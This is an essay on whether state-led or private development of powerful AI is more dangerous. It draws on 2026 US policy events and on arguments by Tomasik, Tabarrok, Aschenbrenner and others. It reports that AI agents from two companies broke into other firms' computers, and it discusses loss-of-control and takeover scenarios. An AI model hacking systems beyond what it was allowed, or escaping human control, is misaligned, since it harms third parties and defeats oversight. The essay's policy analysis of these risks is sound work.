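# Is government AI development more dangerous than private AI development?

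## What counts as government or private development, and what "more dangerous" means

Private companies build most of the world's advanced artificial intelligence (AI), and governments increasingly want to control it. Writers on AI risk disagree about whether it would be more dangerous for governments or companies to build the most powerful AI. Some fear states more because of their money, legal powers and military motives. Others fear companies more, or think that rivalry between projects matters more than who owns them. The disagreement matters because money and people for preventing a catastrophe are scarce, and a safeguard that suits a company with customers and shareholders may be of little use inside a secret military program.

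In September 2025, *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) described AI development as private work under very little government oversight, unlike nuclear weapons, space exploration and telecommunications, where the state had been far more involved. Private firms still do most of the building, but in June 2026 Anthropic withdrew two models because of a US government order, and OpenAI held back a third at the government's request. Both companies remained private but were not entirely free to sell their models, so the terms "government" and "private" need more careful definition than they usually get.

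### The terms

An AI model is a program that gets its abilities from training, in which software adjusts billions of internal numbers until the model does well on large amounts of text and on practice tasks. Compute is the computing power used to train and run a model. It is expensive and fairly easy to measure, so governments can write rules about it.

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people can. Some writers set the bar higher. Hastings-Woodhouse, for instance, means AI that rivals humans in every cognitive domain. Much of the argument about states and companies doesn't depend on the exact definition, so the looser term "powerful AI" is enough. It means AI that can shift military or economic power between countries, whether or not it counts as AGI.

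Such a system could do great harm in two ways. One is misalignment, in which an AI system pursues aims that its developers did not intend. The other is misuse, in which people deliberately use AI to do harm, such as by designing a biological weapon or by seizing power and keeping it. The 2026 International AI Safety Report, as Adam Conner summarizes it in the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, divides the risks in much the same way. It lists loss of control under "malfunctions", separate from misuse, and adds a group of systemic risks such as mass job losses.

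The risk of misalignment depends on how careful and how hurried the developer is, because a misaligned model is dangerous in anyone's hands. The risk of misuse depends largely on what the developer wants and who can stop it. A developer might therefore be less dangerous in one way and more dangerous in the other, as with a slow, thorough but tyrannical ministry or a well-meaning but reckless start-up. Nobody knows how hard alignment will be. Hastings-Woodhouse quotes Anthropic's view that it could be anywhere from very easy to impossible. If it is easy, whether governments or companies are more dangerous depends mostly on which can be trusted with power.

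### Degrees of state involvement

Many arrangements fall between a company that no official visits and a laboratory on a military base, and several of them already exist.

Regulation is the lightest form of government involvement with legal force. Under President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, for example, companies planning to train a model with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations had to notify the government, outline how they would deal with the hazards, and hand over the results of red-teaming (attacking one's own model to find dangerous behavior). As Hastings-Woodhouse notes, the order did not require companies to run any particular test, and President Trump revoked it in January 2025.

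A voluntary promise is an even lighter form of government involvement. On September 29, 2026, Trump and six AI companies signed an accord at the White House on internal controls, audits and board oversight, which Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes as voluntary. The companies promised to let independent auditors assess whether their systems work as the designers intended, and to try to keep their tools from hacking into other systems, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026). The second promise came after OpenAI and Anthropic both reported that their AI agents had recently broken into other companies' computers. The accord is much weaker than a constitution, which is what Trump compared it to.

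A government can also buy AI services from a private developer. OpenAI, for example, has a contract to supply them on the US Defense Department's classified systems. A customer that large has influence that ordinary customers don't. According to the Center for American Progress, OpenAI signed a day after the government acted against Anthropic for trying to negotiate the terms of a similar contract, and the administration has since gone to court to have Anthropic designated a "supply chain risk".

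Giving officials access to a model before its release goes further. In May 2026 Google, Microsoft and Elon Musk's xAI agreed to let the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation evaluate new models before release (*Big Tech companies agree to share AI models with US government*, Washington Examiner, 2026). On June 2 Trump signed an executive order for a broader scheme (*Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, Federal Register, 2026). The director of the National Security Agency, the US signals-intelligence service, uses a classified test of models' hacking abilities to decide which are "covered frontier models". A developer may then give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before passing it to other trusted partners, and may work with the government to choose those partners. Taking part is voluntary, and the order includes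 a clause denying that it authorizes any mandatory license for new models.

Ten days later the Commerce Department used a different power, export controls, which restrict foreigners' access to sensitive goods and technology. A directive Anthropic received on June 12 barred all foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States and including Anthropic's own staff, from using the models Fable 5 and Mythos 5. To comply, the company had to switch both off for every customer, according to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). The letter gave no details of the government's concern. Anthropic understood it to be about a "jailbreak", a way of getting around a model's safeguards, and objected that the technique it had seen demonstrated exposed only minor, previously known software flaws, which other public models could also find. It said a government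 should be able to block unsafe releases, but through a statutory process with clear rules and a basis in technical facts. The law firm Greenberg Traurig, in *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5*, called the directive the first known US use of export controls of its kind.

The department lifted the controls on June 30, and Fable 5 was due back worldwide on July 1. Anthropic had agreed to look for and address security risks, report malicious activity, and cooperate with the government on protocols for these models and future ones. Sobhan (2026) reported in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* that the Commerce Secretary could still reimpose the restrictions. OpenAI had planned an open launch for its GPT-5.6 model, but on June 26, at the government's request, it released the model only to a small group of partners that it had disclosed to the government.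 On July 8, Axios reported that the administration had cleared a broad launch.

Whether the scheme is still voluntary under these conditions is disputed. Conner's analysis for the Center for American Progress treats it as a licensing system in practice, because every developer has now seen what can happen to a company that displeases the government. The Center is a critic of the administration, which may be a reason to discount its reading, but *What Should Be Done* (2026), from the Foundation for American Innovation, another policy institute, had already described the June order as an involuntary licensing regime in practice. On the other side, no statute requires a company to submit a model, and the one outright prohibition lasted less than three weeks. Outsiders cannot settle the matter by reading the rules, because the administration reportedly finished the framework in early August and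 did not publish it. In October, Conner's *The Many Open Questions* (2026) still listed which models the framework covers as something nobody outside could say.

A government shareholding may be a smaller step than any of these, although it looks like a larger one. In August 2025 the US government agreed to take a stake of about 10% in Intel, which makes chips rather than leading AI models. The nearest cases among AI developers involve foreign governments. The sovereign wealth funds of Singapore and Qatar both invested in Anthropic's September 2025 funding round. A minority shareholder has a claim on profits and sometimes a vote, but it does not run the laboratory. It has less say over a model's release than the Commerce Department had in June without owning any shares.

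In a government-led consortium, the state directs a program and brings in companies, universities and its own laboratories to work on it. The main American example is the Genesis Mission, an Energy Department effort to apply AI to science. Trump founded it by executive order on November 24, 2025, and it brings together all 17 of the department's national laboratories and outside partners (U.S. Department of Energy, *DOE Genesis Mission Launched*, 2026). In July 2026, the U.S. Department of Energy (2026) announced more than $800 million in commitments from partners and the first projects it had selected. More than 15 agencies now take part, including NASA and the War Department, according to GovCIO Media's *More Agencies Join Genesis Mission to Further AI-Enabled Research*.

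The mission was still running in December 2026, a year after its launch. The U.S. Department of Energy describes a platform, still under construction, that connects supercomputers, experimental facilities, AI systems and scientific data. The department uses the term "Super Intelligence" throughout because Trump told agencies on September 29 to use it in place of "artificial intelligence". It does not mean that anyone has built a superhuman machine. The mission's stated aims are scientific discovery, energy and national security. The mission shows that the U.S. government can assemble a consortium around AI, but it is weak evidence that the government is trying to build AGI.

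No leading AI developer has clearly been nationalized, meaning that a government has taken ownership or command of it. The United States has done this to the railroads, which President Wilson took control of in December 1917 and the government returned in 1920. A government could also gain similar control without formally nationalizing a company. The Defense Production Act lets the president control the distribution of essential supplies and compel companies to accept contracts necessary for national defense. Hastings-Woodhouse points out that a president who used it to corner the supply of compute might in effect ban large training runs outside a government project. Whether that would work is contested, particularly without the approval of Congress or the courts.

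In the most fully governmental case, a state laboratory builds the model itself. The U.S. Department of Energy's laboratories do this now on a modest scale. The Genesis Mission has a models team drawn from these laboratories, and the department says the team's job is to deliver AI models and tools that can act as collaborators in research.

### A two-part test

*The US Government's Role In Advanced AI Development*, the record of a forecasting workshop with six professional forecasters and five experts on US AI policy, offers a usable line between private and state-led development. It counts a project as state-led if the government both decides whether and when training starts and stops, and acquires the finished model and so decides how to use it.

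For a project to count as government development, officials must have formal authority to start and stop it, but they need not choose the training data or supervise the engineers. The government must also be able to use its copy of the model as it sees fit, though a contractor may keep a copy too.

Two hypothetical cases from the workshop show what government development requires. In the first, the White House gets a daily report on a company's training run and can order a halt, but the president never intervenes and the company releases the model itself. This doesn't count as government development because the government acquires nothing. In the second, a law requires companies to give the government a copy of any model with militarily important abilities, but officials have no part in the training. This doesn't count either, because the government has no control over training. An arrangement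 that combined the two could count.

| Form of involvement | Does the government control the start and end of training? | Does it acquire the model? |
|---|---|---|
| Regulation | Not unless the rules let officials halt a run | No |
| Buying a finished model | No | It gets use of the model on the seller's terms or negotiated ones |
| Commissioning a new model | If the contract gives it that authority | Usually |
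| Access before release | No | No, it examines the model under agreed limits |
| Minority shareholding | No | No |
| Government-led consortium | Depends on the members' agreement | Depends on the members' agreement |
| Nationalized company | Yes | Yes |
| State laboratory | Yes | Yes |

Procurement can therefore count as either government or private development. A ministry that subscribes to a chatbot is a customer, but one that commissions a model, can stop the work and takes delivery of the result is running a state-led project through a contractor.

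By this test, the American interventions of 2026 left development private. Anthropic had finished training Fable 5 and Mythos 5 before the directive arrived, and the directive did not give the government a copy to use as it liked. The test is right about who is building, but neither half of it measures power over release, which Washington used in June and which a government can abuse without owning anything. Conner, writing for the Center for American Progress, imagines an administration that secretly allows one party's national committee access to the newest models before an election and denies it to the other's. A private project under a heavy-handed state may therefore carry some of the dangers that people associate with state projects, and any estimate of the danger of private development has to include them.

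### Likelier to build it, or worse if it does

"Are governments the greater danger?" can mean either "Which sector is more likely to build powerful AI first?" or "Which sector would do more harm if it did?" People easily confuse the two. For example, someone argues that states will build it first because they have the most money, then wrongly treats this as proof that states are the more dangerous builders. Similarly, proving that a military laboratory would be a terrible place to build AGI does not show that one is likely to build it.

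The two answers combine by multiplication. For each sector,

risk from the sector = P(it builds first) × P(catastrophe, given that it builds first).

Here, "catastrophe" means an outcome such as mass death, lasting loss of human control over AI, or a small group's permanent seizure of power, whether it results from misalignment or misuse.

The workshop's central forecast gives a 34% chance that a US government project will be the first to build AI that speeds up AI research tenfold, if anyone in the United States does so by 2035. That leaves 66% for private projects. Suppose, for illustration, that a private project would end in catastrophe 10% of the time and a state-led one 30% of the time. The chance of a catastrophe from a private project is then 0.66 × 0.10 = 6.6%, and the chance of one from a state-led project is 0.34 × 0.30 = 10.2%. The state is the larger source of risk in this example,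 even though a private project is almost twice as likely to come first.

If the 30% were 15%, the order would reverse. The state share would fall to 5.1%, even though a state project would still be more dangerous than a private one. The two shares are equal when the ratio of the dangers is the inverse of the ratio of the chances of building first. With a 34% chance for the state, a state project must be about 1.9 times as dangerous as a private one (0.66 ÷ 0.34) before it accounts for more of the risk. That threshold is very uncertain, because the workshop's participants gave an average 90% interval of 11% to 61% for the same forecast. At 11%, a state project would have to be about eight times as dangerous. At 61%, it would account for more of the risk even if it were somewhat safer than a private one.

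The formula is crude in ways that could mislead. It attributes the whole catastrophe to whoever finishes first, which is reasonable if the first powerful system brings a lasting lead, but less so if several projects finish within months of each other. It also treats "the state" as one builder. The workshop's participants estimated a 46% chance that a successful state-led project would be under military or intelligence control. There is little reason to think such a project would be exactly as dangerous as one under a civilian department, so the figure for the state is an average over these forms, weighted by how likely each is.

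The most serious mistake would be to read "given that" as "because". Governments are most likely to take over AI development when things are already going badly, such as during a military crisis or after a grave accident. State-led projects might therefore end in catastrophe more often than private ones even if government control made no difference to the outcome or improved it, just as patients in intensive care die more often than patients on an ordinary ward. The formula can use the raw conditional probability because it only divides up risk. But anyone deciding whether a government *should* take over a project needs to compare how the same project, at the same moment and facing the same rivals, would turn out under government and private control.

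## The case that states are the greater danger

The case against states starts from their power. A government that wants something badly enough can tax for it, legislate for it, classify it or confiscate it, and a company can do none of those things. Several writers have supplied parts of the argument. Assembled, it runs roughly like this:

1. States can outspend any company.
2. States will come to see powerful AI as a matter of national security.
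3. Once they do, they can ban private work on it, seize it or absorb it, and they will.
4. States will build powerful AI for military advantage and in secret, which makes a catastrophe likelier than it would be in a private project.
5. So state-led projects are both the likeliest source of powerful AI and the worst one.

None of the main contributors defends every step of the argument. Two accept most of the early premises but do not draw the conclusion, which suggests that the steps depend on each other less than they appear to.

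### Money and skill

Brian Tomasik, who writes about reducing large-scale suffering, gave an early version of the first three premises in the Center on Long-Term Risk's *International Cooperation vs. AI Arms Race* (2013). He saw "a decent chance" that governments would build AGI first. He conceded that the US government as a whole was slow and incompetent with computers, but argued that the National Security Agency and DARPA, the military's research agency, were at the cutting edge. He also cited the Manhattan Project, the Space Race and ARPANET, the military-funded precursor to the internet, as examples of what the government can do "when it really tries".

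These precedents are all successes, so they are little evidence of how often a determined government fails. Also, when the Manhattan Project began in 1942, no company was ahead of the US Army in building an atomic bomb, whereas a government that started an AGI project today would start behind several companies.

Sam Altman made a similar prediction about money in *Machine intelligence, part 2*, published in 2015, the year he co-founded OpenAI. He wrote that once governments get serious about superhuman machine intelligence "they are likely to out-resource any private company". Tomasik later quoted the line as agreement that governments will probably dominate AI development in the long run, which is more than Altman wrote. The remark is a parenthesis in a proposal that companies periodically show regulators what their systems can do without disclosing how. Elsewhere in the post, Altman guesses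 that a group of very smart people with a lot of resources will build superhuman machine intelligence, and that US companies will probably be involved in some way. His prediction about money also depends on governments getting serious, and he doesn't say when they will.

Tomasik also posted his essay on LessWrong, a discussion site popular with people who worry about AI risk, where several readers doubted that money would be enough. In that thread, *International cooperation vs. AI arms race*, a commenter asked whether governments had ever been good at innovative software, having heard that they were struggling with simple database websites. This was in December 2013, two months after the botched launch of HealthCare.gov. In another comment, a reader predicted that most top engineers would rather earn $150,000 doing good at Google than $200,000 doing harm for a government. The thread also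 included the worry that organizations that don't earn their money in a market may never learn to recognize talent, in which case a large budget wouldn't buy a good team.

Defenders of governments responded by citing the internet, the NSA's lead in cryptography, and weapons. One noted that few people would say the state failed at building nuclear arsenals, even if it built them inefficiently. A skeptic suggested comparing government space programs with private spaceflight instead.

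The defenders' most useful answer was a brief suggestion that governments might hire private contractors. If that works, the state's own skill at software hardly matters. A government that can commission or commandeer the work only has to keep the people who are good at it. It might fail to keep them, because an engineer who would never have taken a government job may well resign when the government takes over the company.

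### Noticing and taking over

Tomasik's version depends mostly on the third premise. He thought the militaries of powerful countries would eventually step in unless they were very naive. He expected the US military to take the project away from a company such as Google or Facebook, unless the military was already secretly ahead.

He allowed that private work might escape government takeover in three ways. AI might improve itself so quickly (a "foom") that nobody outside would see it coming. The developers might stay hidden for long enough, though better surveillance would make that harder. Or they might move to a safe haven where no government could take them over, although he suspected that other countries would try to prevent this, much as they try to suppress terrorism abroad.

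A LessWrong commenter added a fourth possibility, that governments would overlook AI's potential until it was too late. The commenter wrote that most governments were still noticing the internet, and that probably no one had the job of noticing that a hostile AI was a risk.

That objection no longer holds, at least in Washington. The US government now uses a classified test of models' hacking abilities, and in June 2026 it forced Anthropic to withdraw two models. But officials can recognize that AI is a weapon and still overlook the risk that it might escape their control. The second premise could be true only in this partial sense, which would be worse than if governments had noticed nothing.

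Events have also turned out differently from Tomasik's three escapes. Companies built the leading models openly, in countries whose governments knew about them and could have seized them. Those governments mostly regulated the companies, invested in them and bought from them. Tomasik partly allowed for this. He thought it reasonably likely that governments would end up in control of AI development "or at least partner closely with Google", and the weaker half of that prediction has come true. But a government that partners with Google is often just a customer and doesn't decide when training starts and stops.

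A government takeover could still happen. Altman's post cites SILEX, a laser process for enriching uranium, as a precedent for classifying knowledge that a private company developed. In early 2026 the head of Palantir, a software company with large military contracts, warned that AI companies would be nationalized if they took everyone's white-collar jobs and also let down the military, according to Slashdot's *AI CEOs Worry the Government Will Nationalize AI*. The threat he described is real, though he has an obvious interest in companies serving the military.

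A point from the LessWrong thread helps explain why governments have held back so far. States have historically monopolized weapons of mass destruction, which almost nobody wants except for strategic reasons. Many people want AI for ordinary purposes, and there may be no clear line between civilian and military systems. This gives security agencies more reason to want control of AI, but it also makes a ban or seizure far more expensive. Which consideration matters more probably depends on how frightened the government is, so a long calm period is only modest evidence about what would happen in a crisis.

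### Why "likelier" does not mean "worse"

Even if the first three premises are all true, they bear only on the chance that a state builds powerful AI first, not on the chance of catastrophe if it does.

Altman accepts the early premises but not the conclusion. In *Machine intelligence, part 1*, he called superhuman machine intelligence probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence, and in the second part he proposed government regulation as the remedy. In 2026 he went further, saying "it might be better if building AGI were a government project", as quoted by Slashdot. He also wrote that he was "terrified" of AI companies behaving as if they were more powerful than the government, according to Semafor's *Sam Altman pledges OpenAI deference to government amid Anthropic rift* (2026). He was renegotiating OpenAI's terms with the Pentagon at the time, which is a reason to read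 his deference with some care. But in the same exchange he called the government's dispute with Anthropic "an extremely scary precedent".

Tomasik didn't draw that conclusion either. He feared an arms race between governments but thought it could easily be better than a "Wild West" of a dozen private developers, who would find it harder to coordinate.

### The record of powerful organizations

One argument that states really are worse grew out of a debate about something else. In August 2022 Katja Grace published AI Impacts' *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, where "x-risk" is short for existential risk, the risk of human extinction or a comparably permanent disaster. One of her objections works by substitution. The usual argument for AI risk has three steps:

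- Advanced AI systems will probably pursue goals.
- Those goals will probably be very bad for people, because good ones are hard to find and hard to instill.
- Systems with such goals will be able to take control of the future, either suddenly or by slowly accumulating power.

Grace substitutes "corporations" for "AI systems" in the argument that AI is dangerous. Corporations pursue goals, and one that cares only about revenue may do well for a while and then blatantly harm society once it has enough influence. Corporations also do things far beyond any individual's ability. If the argument were sound, people should expect corporations to destroy humanity or take control of its future, but hardly anyone does. She concludes that the argument "proves too much". Corporations may be safe because the people in them can rein them in, or because they aren't smart or coherent enough, but then the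 argument about AI has to include these differences and show that AI lacks the same restraints.

David Johnston replied that we should look at states rather than corporations, because the governments of the United States and China are much larger and more powerful than any company. If we expect the most powerful AI systems to pose the greatest risks, we should expect the same of the most powerful human organizations. The record of states is also much less comforting. They have built large nuclear stockpiles and have apparently come close to using them many times, which resembles sudden destruction, though on a smaller scale. Some governments have seized a great deal of power and used it disastrously, which resembles the slow route. No government has yet ruled everybody or lasted forever, but Johnston thought it plausible, though not probable, that new technology could change that.

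This is a good answer to Grace, but a weaker argument that states would be worse than companies at building AI. Johnston wasn't trying to show that. He wanted to decide what large organizations can teach us about superintelligent machines, and he concluded only that governments should be included among the organizations studied.

He also thought that corporations might have behaved much as governments did if they had been the most powerful organizations, which counts against using his argument in this way. Governments would never let a company keep a nuclear arsenal, and some companies might keep one if they could. Companies may therefore have a cleaner record because they lacked the opportunity to do similar harm, and powerful AI would give them that opportunity.

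The nuclear record is therefore good evidence that very powerful organizations are dangerous, but not that a state would do more harm than a company with the same system. A company may even be more dangerous in one respect, because its investors expect it to sell something, while a government can keep a dangerous system in reserve as a deterrent.

### Motives

To show that states are more dangerous, one has to identify something about being a state that makes a developer more dangerous. Tomasik suggested that governments might botch AI development because they didn't realize the risks (misalignment), or might use AI and robots for totalitarian purposes (misuse). A LessWrong commenter replied to the first point that private companies and individuals might botch it too. That is fair, since Tomasik had given no reason to think governments would be more ignorant than anyone else.

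The same commenter worried more specifically that an existing agency with plenty of money, such as the military or an intelligence service, would misuse AI by building one to further its own narrow goals rather than the interests of the whole country. The commenter thought this more likely than a secret government project to remake the world. The agency's goals might start with spying on an enemy premier or putting down a revolution and end with controlling all citizens.

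Tabarrok (2024), in *AI Regulation is Unsafe*, argues that governments have incentives to choose badly. Nearly all the costs of an existential catastrophe fall outside any one government's borders and beyond its leaders' current term, so he expects leaders to ignore them, as they do with public debt and climate change, whereas the benefits of a military lead come sooner and at home. His main precedent is nuclear technology, which governments regulated strictly. Civilian nuclear power stagnated while governments raced to build the most dangerous weapons in history. He expects government control of AI to slow progress overall but speed up the worst uses relative to the rest. He adds that governments may be less interested in safety techniques than companies are, or less skilled at them.

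That last point is important, but he offers little evidence for it. Richard Ngo shared the concern in a reply to another commenter under Tabarrok's post on LessWrong. He thought the kind of regulation that the most pessimistic people want had a significant chance of causing a catastrophe, either because it would lead to totalitarianism or because governments would be worse at alignment than companies. He wrote that he was "not sure" how high the chance was.

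In response to the point about short horizons, a LessWrong user called cousin_it asked why anyone would then entrust the problem to firms, "which only care about their own profit in the next quarter". Tabarrok replied that firms are better than governments at weighing future costs, because the price of an asset reflects what it will earn later. A retiring farmer, for example, has a reason not to exhaust the soil in the last season, because that would lower the farm's sale price.

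This reasoning holds for soil, because the buyer would bear the damage and so pays less for the land. It works badly for a disaster that strikes everyone. Suppose a company can take a gamble with a 99% chance of doubling its value and a 1% chance of killing everybody. If the company is worth 1 now, its expected value after the gamble is 0.99 × 2 = 1.98. The gamble looks very good for shareholders on paper because the share price doesn't include the lives of everybody else. Asset prices may make owners consider the long term, but they don't account for harm to outsiders, and Tabarrok himself accepts that private development causes large harms of that kind. His argument about elections shows that governments have bad incentives, but not that companies have better ones.

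David Mathers, replying to Tabarrok on military competition, argued that the "amount of government" is not a single quantity. A government could do very little to restrict OpenAI or Anthropic and still spend a great deal on military AI. Regulating companies and militarizing AI are separate choices, so fear of militarization is no reason to oppose regulation, and may even be a reason to support it. Companies do much of the basic science for commercial reasons, so rules that slow them down would slow military applications as well.

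This reply refutes the claim in Tabarrok's title but not his claim about motives, which the fourth premise depends on. A government that builds AI to gain a military lead may be dangerous whether or not it also regulates companies.

Mathers also questioned whether governments reliably put short-term advantage before safety, pointing out that a member of President Biden's cabinet had wanted Paul Christiano, a well-known alignment researcher, in a top job at the government's AI safety institute. Oliver Sourbut, who worked at the British equivalent, replied to Tabarrok that his institute was studying both misuse and misalignment. Sourbut admitted that he didn't fully understand how this had come about, and called the situation "contingent and precious".

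In January 2026 the Department of War (2026), as the Trump administration calls the Defense Department, issued an AI strategy that could illustrate Tabarrok's argument. Pete Hegseth, the department's head, tells commanders to treat moving too slowly as a greater danger than "imperfect alignment". He says "blockers" must be removed from areas including testing and certification, and he creates a monthly board that can waive any requirement that isn't in statute. Contracts for AI services must allow "any lawful use". He said in a speech that the department now treated such barriers as "operational risks", according to Air University's *War Department SWAT Team Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development*.

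The phrase about alignment is ambiguous. Hegseth doesn't define it, and since he is writing about putting AI into use, he may have meant unreliable tools rather than systems that escape human control. The strategy is also a plan for buying models. Hegseth wants soldiers to have the newest ones within 30 days of their public release, and he prefers competition among small teams to central planning. So the document supports the premise about military motives but counts against the prediction that the military will build powerful AI itself. Even if the military only buys AI, though, its hurry can push private developers toward the choices that people fear from a state project.

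Abiri (2025) argues in *Mutually Assured Deregulation* that since 2022 many policymakers around the world have come to believe that dismantling safety oversight will bring security through dominance in AI. Katzke and Futerman (2024) think the usual reasons for a state to race are also reasons to fear the race. If superintelligence would give a decisive military advantage and states put their own survival first, racing makes war between great powers, loss of control and damage to liberal democracy more likely. However, their argument is as much about rivalry as about states, and companies also have rivals.

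States also differ in how bad their motives are. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, wrote in January 2026 that "AI-enabled authoritarianism terrifies me", and had China particularly in mind (Axios, *Behind the Curtain*, 2026). He also discussed AI companies as a risk, which he found "somewhat awkward" to say as the head of one. Someone who shares his fear of authoritarian states has no particular reason to prefer a company to a democratic state.

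### Secrecy

Secrecy is the clearest difference between states and companies in the fourth premise. The AI Futures Project's *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical* argues that secret training makes both loss of control and concentration of power more likely. When few people know what a system can do, fewer experts can spot a flaw in the plan for controlling it, and fewer people can object if its owners misuse it.

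The Manhattan Project stayed hidden from most members of Congress, who might have overseen it, but Soviet spies still infiltrated it. A secret AGI project could likewise lose outside scrutiny without gaining much protection from its main rival.

A company's secrecy is easier to break than a government's, although a company could also train a system for months before telling anyone. Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the AI Futures Project, suggested in his exchange with Tabarrok's readers that developers should have to tell the public what their internal systems can do and publish their reasons for thinking those systems will behave as intended. A government can impose such a rule on companies while exempting its own laboratories, classifying the results, and imprisoning people who reveal them. The Department of War already keeps some of its AI initiatives in a classified annex.

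Secrecy could make a state project more dangerous than a private one, but this concern applies much more to a military program that hides its existence than to a civilian consortium such as the Genesis Mission, which announces its partners and works with universities. If Congress and outside experts could inspect a state project, it might be less secret than a private one.

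## The case that private companies are the greater danger

A company can be dangerous without the secrecy and military ambition that are reasons to fear a state project. People who consider companies the greater danger usually make four complaints. Investors and rivals push companies to release models too early. The owners keep most of the profits while everybody shares the risks. Companies can't protect their models from foreign intelligence services. And nobody elected the people who run the companies.

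The amount of money invested in AI makes it plausible that private companies rush to release their models. Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft spent about $420 billion on AI infrastructure in 2025, and forecasts put American AI investment in 2026 at close to $600 billion, according to the Congressional Research Service's *AI Investments and Potential Government Stakes in Private AI Firms* (2026). Investors who have put in that much want revenue, and a finished model earns little while its developer is still testing it. This gives developers a reason to hurry, but it doesn't show how much they do.

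The second complaint is about both safety and fairness, and Senator Bernie Sanders concentrates on fairness. In *The Public Should Own Half of the Big A.I. Companies*, he argues that the public has a claim on what AI models earn because developers trained them on humanity's books, songs, computer code and conversations, mostly without permission or payment. This argument does not depend on AI being dangerous. But he also fears that AI smarter than people could come to act independently, and he objects that a handful of billionaires are making the decisions with "virtually no democratic input".

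### Aschenbrenner's government project

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, developed the complaints about security and accountability most fully in *The Project*, part of *Situational Awareness* (2024). Like Tomasik, he predicts that the state will take over, but he welcomes it. He expects some form of US government AGI project by 2027 or 2028, with a core team of a few hundred researchers at a secure site. He says he almost never favors heavy government involvement in an industry, and that he held the same view about AGI until he joined an AI lab.

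Aschenbrenner's argument about accountability starts from the claim that superintelligence, meaning AI much smarter than humans, will at first be the most powerful military weapon. A chief executive who alone controlled it might be able to overthrow the US government, and wouldn't need the staff's cooperation because AI would already be doing most of their work. A rogue employee might also do great damage unnoticed. Aschenbrenner trusts governments more because they have courts, constitutions and generals who refuse illegal orders, which have restrained state power for hundreds of years. The special governance structures of AI companies, he writes, "collapsed the first time they were tested". He presumably means OpenAI's nonprofit board, which dismissed Sam Altman in November 2023 and had to take him back within days.

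This argument is about misuse, and it depends on how well institutions would restrain the government. Whether they would stop a president from abusing the system is a separate and difficult question. The state also has power over today's companies, as Anthropic learned in June 2026. But Aschenbrenner is worried about much more powerful systems, and a company that had one might not obey the state.

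He thinks a private company probably couldn't stop Chinese intelligence from stealing its model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, if Chinese intelligence made a full effort. Whoever has the weights has a copy of the system. Protecting them would take extreme vetting and constant monitoring of researchers, along with physical defense of the data centers. If a rival stole them, the company's precautions would no longer matter much, because the rival would choose how carefully to use its copy.

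The security argument supports close cooperation between companies and the government, but it doesn't justify government control on its own. An intelligence agency could vet a company's staff and guard its buildings without deciding what the company trains. Aschenbrenner goes too far when he says that security alone is in some sense enough to require a government project, because he also needs the argument about accountability.

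On safety, he argues that competition could make every company rush through the period when AI is speeding up its own development. A country with a lead might want to use some of it to solve safety problems, but its companies would have to slow down together. He doubts that regulation could keep up with a situation that changed every week. He imagines having to decide whether to delay the next training run by three months because of ambiguous alignment tests, just as intelligence reports arrive that China has stolen the weights and is racing ahead.

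It's not obvious that officials would decide this better than executives. Aschenbrenner is "not confident" that a government project would be competent, and he calls its competence perhaps the most important open question. So he gives good reasons why companies might fail, but much weaker ones for thinking that a government would fail less often. He also wants the project to beat authoritarian countries to superintelligence, so merging the American companies would relieve the pressure they put on each other, but not the pressure from abroad.

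The Manhattan Project, Aschenbrenner's main model, began badly. After Albert Einstein wrote to President Roosevelt in 1939, the government formed a committee, but the physicist Enrico Fermi waited months for $6,000 of research money. In 1941 a British report concluded that a bomb was inevitable, and the committee ignored it for months. Leo Szilard, who had drafted Einstein's letter, believed that official slowness set the project back at least a year. Aschenbrenner expects the government to be just as late and clumsy with AI, which is partly why he wants it to start early. If it stepped in only at the end, it would have no time to improve security or get a merged laboratory working, and the secrets might already have been stolen.

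The project need not involve formal nationalization. He compares it to the Defense Department's relationship with Boeing or Lockheed Martin, or to a joint venture that AI developers and cloud-computing companies would enter with the government more or less voluntarily. He suggests that the Senate confirm the key officials, to avoid repeating the Manhattan Project's secrecy. Once the danger had passed, companies could sell civilian applications, much as Boeing used its experience with bombers to build the 707 airliner.

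This would be a state-led project even if it used private contractors, and it would change who decides on training as well as who profits. By December 2026, the US government had restricted the release of private models but had not announced such a project. Aschenbrenner's timeline allows another year or two for that to happen.

### One agency or a public competitor

A blunter proposal is to ban companies from building AGI and hire their researchers into a single new agency. The reasoning is that AGI is a winner-takes-all prize, so each company puts its model's abilities ahead of safety for fear of losing. An agency with all the talent would have less reason to fear being overtaken and could spend more time on alignment. It might also build a system that served the public rather than shareholders.

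Replacing the companies with a government agency would transfer every decision about training to the government. How much safer that would be depends on how close foreign competitors are. With a lead of several years, the agency could work slowly, but with a lead of a few months it would be under much the same pressure as the companies it replaced. Founding the agency might shorten the lead if other governments took it as the start of an arms race. The agency could also have more money than the companies to spend on making its systems more capable. Fewer officials than AI researchers have thought about how such systems might escape human control. Supporters can reply that the agency could recruit from every country and promise to share the benefits. That would help if other governments believed the promise, but American officials mostly talk about staying ahead of China.

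The security technologist Bruce Schneier and his co-author Nathan Sanders would keep the companies and add a public competitor. In *On the Need for an AI Public Option* (Schneier on Security, 2023), they proposed that federal agencies develop widely reusable models in the public interest. A competitive model then cost upward of $100 million in computing per training run, which governments could afford. Governments could leave chips and data centers to private firms. Buying a finished model wouldn't be enough, because the public would have no detailed insight into how it worked or how the company trained it.

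They worry less about extinction than about an AI assistant that hears everything its user says and quietly works for the company that made it. They accept that a public model might be worse and improve more slowly, but think wider access would be worth it. One of Schneier's readers objected that Congress can get AI expertise only from the private sector, and usually contracts out big technical projects anyway. Another asked what would stop the cloud companies from spying on the public model or manipulating it.

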